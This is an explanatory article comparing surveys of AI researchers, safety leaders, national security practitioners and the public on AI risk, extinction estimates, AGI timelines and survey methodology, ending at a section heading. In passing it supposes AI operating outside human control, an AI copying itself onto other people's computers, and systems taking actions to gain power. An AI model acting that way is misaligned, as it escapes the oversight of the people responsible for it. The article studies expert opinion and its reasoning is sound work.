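*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The sample was broader than the AI Impacts sample because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

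These researchers were hopeful about AI in general. 87% said that its benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were in balance, while only 9% said that the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

The UCL team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Researchers read the 3,718 answers and assigned each one to up to three of 51 categories. The table gives the four most common categories and four that concern advanced AI or the loss of human control.

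| Main worry in the 2024 UCL survey | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers that the survey "suggests not". That conclusion is too strong because the question allowed each person only one worry. Karanam also acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

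The answers are split into 51 categories, so every worry looks like a minority concern, and even the most common accounts for only about one answer in nine. The categories also separate related fears. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, so some answers about control and disempowerment belong under it. Adding those two categories to the 3.4% gives at most 8.4%, and less if some answers were counted in more than one category.

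Existential risk remains a relatively uncommon main worry even when counted generously, because combining categories makes the other worries larger too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. One respondent said they were worried not about a superintelligent system going rogue but about people using far less intelligent AI for their own benefit.

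Respondents' main worries differed somewhat with their views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the team left undefined. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

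The researchers who believed in AGI were more likely to worry about catastrophe and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though those who worried may not have been the same people as those who wanted speed. In the public debate, by contrast, people who take AGI seriously and fear for humanity often want to slow down.

### Why a small worry can go with a sizeable probability

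Suppose a researcher thinks AI is almost certain to spread false information over the next few years and has a 5% chance of eventually causing human extinction. If asked what worries them most, they may well say misinformation, because it is already happening and they have seen it do damage. The UCL team would then not count them among those worried about existential risk, even though their 5% estimate matches the AI Impacts median.

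The AI Impacts survey provides direct evidence for this explanation. It asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, then authoritarian control of populations and dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, both at 73%. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios from most to least extreme concern, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set came seventh. The researchers, whose median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, were therefore more concerned about everyday and political harms than about a misaligned machine, much like the UCL respondents.

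The two surveys also prompted people differently. The AI Impacts survey asked respondents for a numerical estimate of the risk of human extinction, while the UCL survey left them to think of extinction themselves. Someone who rarely thinks about extinction can still give a sincere estimate when asked.

If the UCL respondents were like those of AI Impacts, 38% of them would have given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Only 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry, so at least nine in ten of that 38% would have named something else. One could argue that even a 5% chance of extinction should be anyone's greatest worry, because extinction is so much worse than misinformation. Their reasons for answering otherwise may resemble those of the American voters who think extinction likely but rank other issues higher. Some may have answered with little thought, and others may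 see nothing they could do. A person's main worry also depends on what they value, and many people care more about harm to their own society now than about humanity's distant future.

The UCL result is therefore good evidence that extinction does not dominate most researchers' thinking about AI, but it does not show that they consider extinction impossible or very improbable. The AI Impacts estimates are not evidence that the typical researcher is preoccupied with extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all, arguing that it treats them as having special knowledge of the future.

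### Two camps or one wide spread

In Grace and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. The published mean is too low for many of that 38% to have given very high probabilities, so researchers aren't split into doomers and boosters in similar numbers.

To see why, suppose that everyone gave the lowest answer possible for their group, which is 0%, 5% or 10%. The mean would then be:

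(42% × 0) + (20% × 5%) + (38% × 10%) = 4.8%

The actual mean was 9%, which is 4.2 percentage points higher than if every respondent had given the minimum. Moving 1% of respondents from an answer of 10% to 50% would raise the mean by 0.4 points. So at most about 10.5% of the researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not, or about 12% allowing for rounding in the published figures. The true share is probably much smaller, because many of the others must have given more than the minimum.

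Researchers' estimates of the risk are concentrated at the low end, with a long tail of higher ones. That tail may include a small cluster of very pessimistic researchers, and answers probably bunch at round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. But there is no second peak comparable in size to the one at the low end.

Researchers whose estimates form a single wide spread can still disagree a lot. One who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 20% differ by a factor of twenty, which could greatly affect how much a society should spend on prevention. Grace and colleagues found a similar range in respondents' overall expectations, from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic. They also asked whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as taking actions to gain power. No more than 55% of researchers answered "very likely" or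 "very unlikely" about any trait, which suggests that many were unsure themselves, in addition to disagreeing with one another.

Other surveys have found a similar pattern. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, cited by Grace and colleagues, 52% were somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up, 20% were extremely optimistic, 15% were somewhat pessimistic, and 2% were extremely pessimistic. The most common answer was a mild one, as with the question about the preferred speed of progress.

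Bao, Calice and Brossard, whose work O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group them by the similarity of their answers. The largest group, at 40.9%, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were "ambiguous", 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. This kind of method usually finds groups, so the result doesn't prove that researchers fall into distinct types. Even with this method, the positive and sceptical groups together made up less than a third of the scientists.

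The way researchers report a survey result can make a range of views look like two opposing camps. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The respondents may have differed about what "plausible" means as well as about the danger, and a researcher who put the chance at 5% could reasonably have given either answer.

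## How much do expert answers depend on who is asked and how?

The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. People who work on AI safety have given a median of 25% for a similar outcome, and median answers from a group of national security specialists ranged from under 1% to 33%, depending on the event. This variation comes partly from real differences of opinion and partly from how the organisers chose respondents and phrased questions.

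### AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

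In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about almost the same outcome within the next 100 years, and the median estimate was 5%. None of the 59 safety leaders gave less than 5%, so their lowest estimate was about the same as the typical AI researcher's.

The two questions are too similar for their wording to explain much of this gap. Progress in AI between 2023 and 2026 may explain some of it, but most probably comes from selection. AI safety attracts people who are already worried, and the organisers invited prominent people from that field. Similarly, a survey of priests would find more belief in God than a survey of the whole population, but the difference would not show whether God exists. Some critics in the field also complained that most of the guests came from one of several schools of thought about existential risk.

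Even this group disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 14% to 50%. They also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they are today were gone. The 25% is therefore not safety leaders' estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

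### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Between April and July 2026, it surveyed 111 officials, military officers and outside specialists, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. But only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

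| Respondents | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% gave at least 10% |
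| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI causes extinction within 50 years | Most gave less than 1% |

The practitioners' answers are compatible if they expect most losses of control to be limited or temporary. An AI system would be outside human control whether it spent a week copying itself onto other people's computers or ruled the world permanently. The practitioners would seem more alarmed than AI safety leaders if we looked only at the 33%, and calmer than AI researchers if we looked only at the extinction figure.

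The institute invited 350 people and nearly a third took part, about twice the share in the AI Impacts survey. The higher response rate does not make the sample more representative, because the institute found people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, supported the survey, though the low figures for extinction are probably not what a campaigner would want.

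Selection can also happen within a survey, when people leave some questions unanswered. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both questions behind this comparison. Of those 56, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level. That is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the sample.

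### What a low response rate can do

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who do not. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, compared with about 4% of those whom the UCL team emailed. The size of the error is:

error = share who did not respond × (result among responders − result among non-responders)

In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of responders gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Suppose that only 28% of non-responders would have done so. The share among everyone contacted would then be:

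(15% × 38%) + (85% × 28%) = 29.5%

The published figure would be 8.5 percentage points too high. If only 4% had responded and the difference of opinion were the same, the error would be slightly larger, at 9.6 points. A low response rate matters mainly because it leaves more room for people's opinions to affect whether they take part, but we can't tell from the rate whether that happened. The true share giving 10% or more would be about 6% if no non-responders would have given such an answer, and about 91% if all of them would have.

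A fairly small difference between responders and non-responders could also change the median of 5% that headlines quote. Since 58% of responders gave at least 5%, the median for everyone contacted would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-responders would have given that much. It might then be 3% or 4%, which would hardly change the practical meaning of the result.

### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

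Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, responded to this concern in the organization's *FAQ*, published in October 2025. AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, all those from the six chosen publication venues for whom it could find contact details. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organization also sent reminders and paid respondents, typically $50, so that people without strong views would have a reason to take part.

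Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

The best evidence against a large bias comes from researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%, and people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to raise the alarm about it. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, so a large turnout of AI safety researchers cannot have produced the median.

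That evidence does not rule out the opposite problem, that sceptics stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a sceptic and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part after reading the questions (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-responders to explain why they had not taken part, but only 12 did. Two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

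Two cases in a sample of 12 are far too few to show how common this is, but we can calculate how common it would have to be to bring the median below 5%. If a tenth of non-responders stayed away because they think the risk negligible, and the rest had the same views as the responders, about 53% of everyone contacted would still give at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The median would fall below 5% only if roughly one in six non-responders stayed away for that reason.

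Some groups were less likely to respond, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Their lower response rate would have made the results slightly too optimistic.

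Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers would be more likely to answer the survey because they receive less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so such a skew probably did not matter much. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers there may well be more concerned with present harms, and the survey cannot show how they would have answered.

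Grace criticises the UCL survey for its lower response rate and for not reporting any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. Grace has an interest in the comparison, but the criticism is fair. Still, non-response bias is unlikely to account for the UCL finding that few researchers name existential risk as their main worry. For existential risk to be named as often as malicious use among everyone emailed, non-responders would have to have named it about three times as often as responders did.

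### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of wording comes from a survey of the public, not of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

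In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first gave participants ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. It then asked them to state each risk as "1 in X". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

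The 5% estimate for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

Most percentages in everyday life are between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may choose a small number from that range. Odds usually come up in connection with lotteries and freak accidents, where the same person may think in millions. But the institute changed the examples as well as the response format, and the examples about lightning and a newborn becoming president may have lowered the answers as much as the format did. It is also doubtful that people really believe the lower figure, which implies that extinction from AI this century is a third as likely as a given baby becoming president.

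Nobody has shown that AI researchers would react the same way. Grace argues that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Rounding is even less likely to explain the many estimates of 10% and above. AI Impacts also found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought less about it, even though they had had more time to notice that a small percentage can still be a large risk.

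The superforecasters' answers partly support Grace. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is well below the AI researchers' 5%, which was for a broader outcome, but more than 100,000 times the answer the public gave in odds.

Researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This suggests that AI safety enthusiasts did not distort the survey, but 5% may also simply be what an educated person writes for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The similar answers to AI Impacts' four questions about such disasters can't exclude this explanation, because all four required percentages. A better test would randomly assign AI researchers to one format or the other.

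### Tasks, jobs and dates

Wording also has a large effect on forecasts of when AI will match people. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

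A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both questions were about what is feasible, so slow adoption by employers cannot explain the gap of roughly 70 years. AI Impacts also found a gap of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so the result is not limited to one survey.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out differences between the questions. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that "every task" does not. AI Impacts also told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The two forecasts are much closer for early arrival, with a 10% chance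 of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. For anyone planning for the possibility of rapid AI progress, the difference between the forecasts therefore matters less than the 50% dates suggest.

The safety leaders in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. This is less demanding than full automation of labour because it leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs. The respondents were also a different kind of expert and answered more than two years later. Any of these differences could explain the 83-year gap between 2033 and 2116, and the two results alone cannot show how much each contributes.

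Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for probabilities or years. AI Impacts asked half its respondents how likely HLMI would be by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. It asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years. Seeing dates up to 50 years away may have made a long wait seem more reasonable to the first group.

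### Leading questions, mechanisms and funding

Dietterich complained to Scientific American that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. But the questions without that assumption did not produce lower estimates.

Asking about extinction may still make it seem more plausible. In response to criticism that the survey dwells on such risks, Grace notes that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This makes the survey as a whole less one-sided, but it does not remove any effect of the extinction questions themselves.

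Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He objected that it did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI would be able to do or when. He also feared that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems. One question did name a general cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, but it did not explain how that would lead to extinction, and respondents did not have to support their answers.

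Grace concedes part of this. Some respondents wrote about disasters other than extinction, and AI Impacts cannot tell how much of the 5% refers to everyone literally dying. Headlines that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity were therefore more precise than the survey answers.

Some of the criticism was about AI Impacts' funding. It has received money from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with this focus, which they thought came at the expense of other issues. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents,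 and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to create it.

This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that AI Impacts wanted particular results. It is less convincing as a defence of the survey's choice of subject, since an organisation with a different outlook might have asked mostly about privacy or discrimination.

Dietterich's most basic objection was that most respondents do not carry out a careful risk analysis before giving a number. Grace largely agrees, and says the figures are rough estimates that should prompt more thorough study. They differ on whether the guesses are worth collecting in the meantime. Grace argues that they are, because governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway, and because many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried.

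### Which findings survive

Grace's point about that assumption holds even in the worst case for non-response. Of the 2,704 researchers who answered the question about HLMI, 38%, or more than 1,000 people, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if none of the non-responders agreed with them, they make up about 5% of everyone AI Impacts contacted, so concern about catastrophe is not limited to a few eccentrics.

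The 5% median is much less reliable. A moderate difference between responders and non-responders could lower it, and a different response format might change it far more. A safer conclusion is that the typical researcher who answered thinks catastrophe is unlikely but does not dismiss it. No single date for HLMI is very reliable either. The shift towards earlier dates is more reliable, because AI Impacts used nearly the same questions each time. In 2023, even the group whose format produced later dates expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

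The gap between safety leaders and other AI researchers is also too large for question wording to explain, but selection effects make it weak evidence about who is right.

Non-response is unlikely to have hidden two opposing camps among AI researchers. Most estimates are already low, and a large group of missing sceptics would only add to them. The response format is a more serious problem for this finding. When a survey asks for percentages, a researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million and another who thinks it is one in a hundred may both write 1%, and so appear to agree.

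## Where do experts and the public differ when asked the same questions?

Wording can change answers so much that comparing a poll of the public with a separate survey of researchers is risky. A few studies reduce this problem by asking both groups matching questions. In these studies, experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, but the two groups worry about many of the same harms and have similar views on regulation. Few of the questions are about catastrophe.

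### Hopes for AI in the United States

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

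No official list of AI experts exists, so Pew identified authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and asked them to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so a lawyer who studies hiring software could count as an expert. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the adult population but could not weight the experts' answers in the same way, because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the field. The 56% therefore describes only the experts who replied.

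| Answer in Pew's 2024 surveys | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
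| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) that the same share of experts and the public, 38%, were equally excited and concerned about AI. Most of the other experts were more excited than concerned, while most of the rest of the public were more concerned.

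Despite their hopes about work, many experts expected AI to reduce jobs in some occupations. About three-quarters of experts and of the public expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more of each group expected fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. Experts were much more likely than the public to expect losses among truck drivers (62% to 33%), while the public was more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. Some experts presumably think AI will replace certain workers but make many others more productive.

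The two groups agree on regulation even though they expect very different results from AI. An expert who thinks AI will benefit the country may still want stricter rules, perhaps to make those benefits more likely. Majorities of both groups (62% of the public and 53% of experts) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

### Forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public

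In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions in successive waves. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel also includes superforecasters, most of whom qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

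The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public forecast that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. These forecasts come from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

LEAP's figure for experts is almost the same as Pew's, but its figure for the public is 25 points higher. This difference is more likely to come from LEAP's sample than from a change in opinion during the 20 months between the surveys. The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, which used a probability sample, still found only 18% of Americans expecting a positive effect over ten years. LEAP's public members are mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the population, but weighting by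 characteristics such as age or sex can't correct for keen survey-takers thinking differently from everyone else. Pew's gap of 39 points is therefore probably closer to the truth than LEAP's gap of about 16.

LEAP also asked whether AI would make people better or worse at particular things. Among experts, 72.7% expected people to become better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

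### How much AI will change, and when

LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, to measure how important its panelists expect AI to be. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Panelists assign a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040, and the probabilities add up to 100%.

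On average, experts gave a 70% chance to level 8 or above (35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10). Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. Over those nine months, the experts' average had risen by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07, widening the gap between them.

A high answer on the scale can reflect either good or bad effects. An AI that wiped out humanity would belong near the top, as would one that cured most diseases. Pessimists who fear superintelligence should therefore give high answers, so the public's lower answers suggest that this fear is not the main reason for its pessimism. Many people seem to expect AI to be a disappointing or harmful technology with a fairly ordinary level of impact.

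Wave 8 also included a question about AGI. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

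The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it arrives this century, and the median expert sees a 20% chance that it won't. For someone with exactly the median expert's views, the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance would be 62.5% (50 ÷ 80), halfway between the chances given for 2050 and 2065.

LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Their median answers were 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively. The groups nearly agreed on how long the tasks AI could complete at that success rate would be by the end of 2026, with median answers of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. Their short-term forecasts may be close because everyone could start from the record at the time, 1.5 hours, but they extended the trend differently.

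### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

One of LEAP's best-known results, from its first wave, is less reliable. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would best match reality. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030.

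That is a forecast of a vote. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. If it happens, they expect 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, they expect 10% to choose it anyway. Their average forecast for the vote is:

(20% × 80%) + (80% × 10%) = 24%

Another panelist might think rapid progress is impossible but expect 24% of colleagues to be overly enthusiastic. That panelist would give the same 24% answer as the one who sees a one in five chance of rapid progress.

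The blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents probably misread the question too, because it was three and a half pages long and mostly described the scenarios. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The 23% could therefore be a probability, a vote share or a mixture of the two.

The institute corrected its wording, and now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about the panel's verdict, arguing that researchers can later check a forecast of a vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's main findings. titotal accepts that the error does not invalidate the rest of the report, but suggests also asking people for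 their own probabilities.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option. This objection may matter more for comparisons with the public, because LEAP's public members generally expect less progress than its experts. Wave 8's software forecasts avoid both problems because they concern measurable results. The AGI question avoids only some of the difficulty. It asks for a real probability, but that probability is of what the panel will agree on.

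### Benefits and harms in Britain

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked AI researchers questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Among the researchers, 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

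When the public and the researchers chose negative effects from a list, however, their top three were the same: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

The comparison is rougher than Pew's because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later. Nationality probably matters little, since researchers based in Britain gave similar answers to the others. The delay might matter more because AI products were changing quickly. Still, public opinion would have to change a great deal to close the gap on benefits.

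Bao, Calice and Brossard, whose survey of AI scientists O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, also compared scientists with the public. The positive group included 20.6% of scientists but only 4.4% of the public, while the sceptical group included 9.5% of scientists and 25.3% of the public. Scientists were therefore more hopeful, but about 30% of each sample held a one-sided view, either positive or sceptical.

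### Seventy-one possible futures

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University compared opinions on a much wider range of outcomes. According to *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), they surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, and about 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated a random selection from 71 statements about AI in ten years' time. They ran the survey in early 2023, and the journal *AI & Society* published the results later.

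*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100. A negative likelihood means people thought the event unlikely, and a negative value means they thought it bad.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
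| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | +17.6 | −3.9 | −22.3 |
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 | −92.1 | −66.1 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +79.0 | +47.0 | +60.5 | +16.0 |
| improves our health | +69.3 | +19.7 | +56.0 | +23.8 |

Both groups expected criminals to misuse AI and thought this very bad, and both welcomed AI in medical diagnosis. Across all 71 statements, the experts rated likelihood and benefit higher, and risk lower, than the public did.

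The public's answers were also closer to the middle of the scale. The public rated AI destroying humanity as unlikely (−19.8) and AI improving health as likely (+19.7), while the experts were confident about both. People who know little about a subject may choose middle answers, and averaging the answers of people who disagree also gives a result nearer the middle. This could make the public look more worried about extinction and less hopeful about medicine than the experts, even if it isn't generally pessimistic.

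Caution about extreme answers cannot explain all the differences, though. The public thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI, while the experts thought it unlikely. Such caution would bring ratings closer to zero but would not move them from one side of zero to the other.

### Whether the public simply knows less

One explanation for the gap is that the public does not understand AI. Roshni Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that AI researchers often make this assumption, known as the "deficit model". Modhvadia's survey of 3,513 British adults did find large gaps in awareness. For example, only 18% had heard that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. But Modhvadia argues that people can have considered views about AI's effects on society without knowing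 how it works.

Differences in knowledge probably explain some specific answers. In Pew's survey, 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, which may be why so few members of the public expected truck drivers to lose work. But ignorance does not seem to be the main cause of the public's fears, because worries about bias and inaccurate information do not shrink among experts. Experts were also more alarmed than the public about truck drivers' jobs, so knowing more about AI can increase worry as well as reduce it.

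LEAP's superforecasters, most of whom are not AI specialists, were more optimistic than its experts. This suggests that optimism doesn't require technical knowledge, although the superforecasters must know more about AI than most people after answering questions about it for months.

### Personal stake, sex, income and trust

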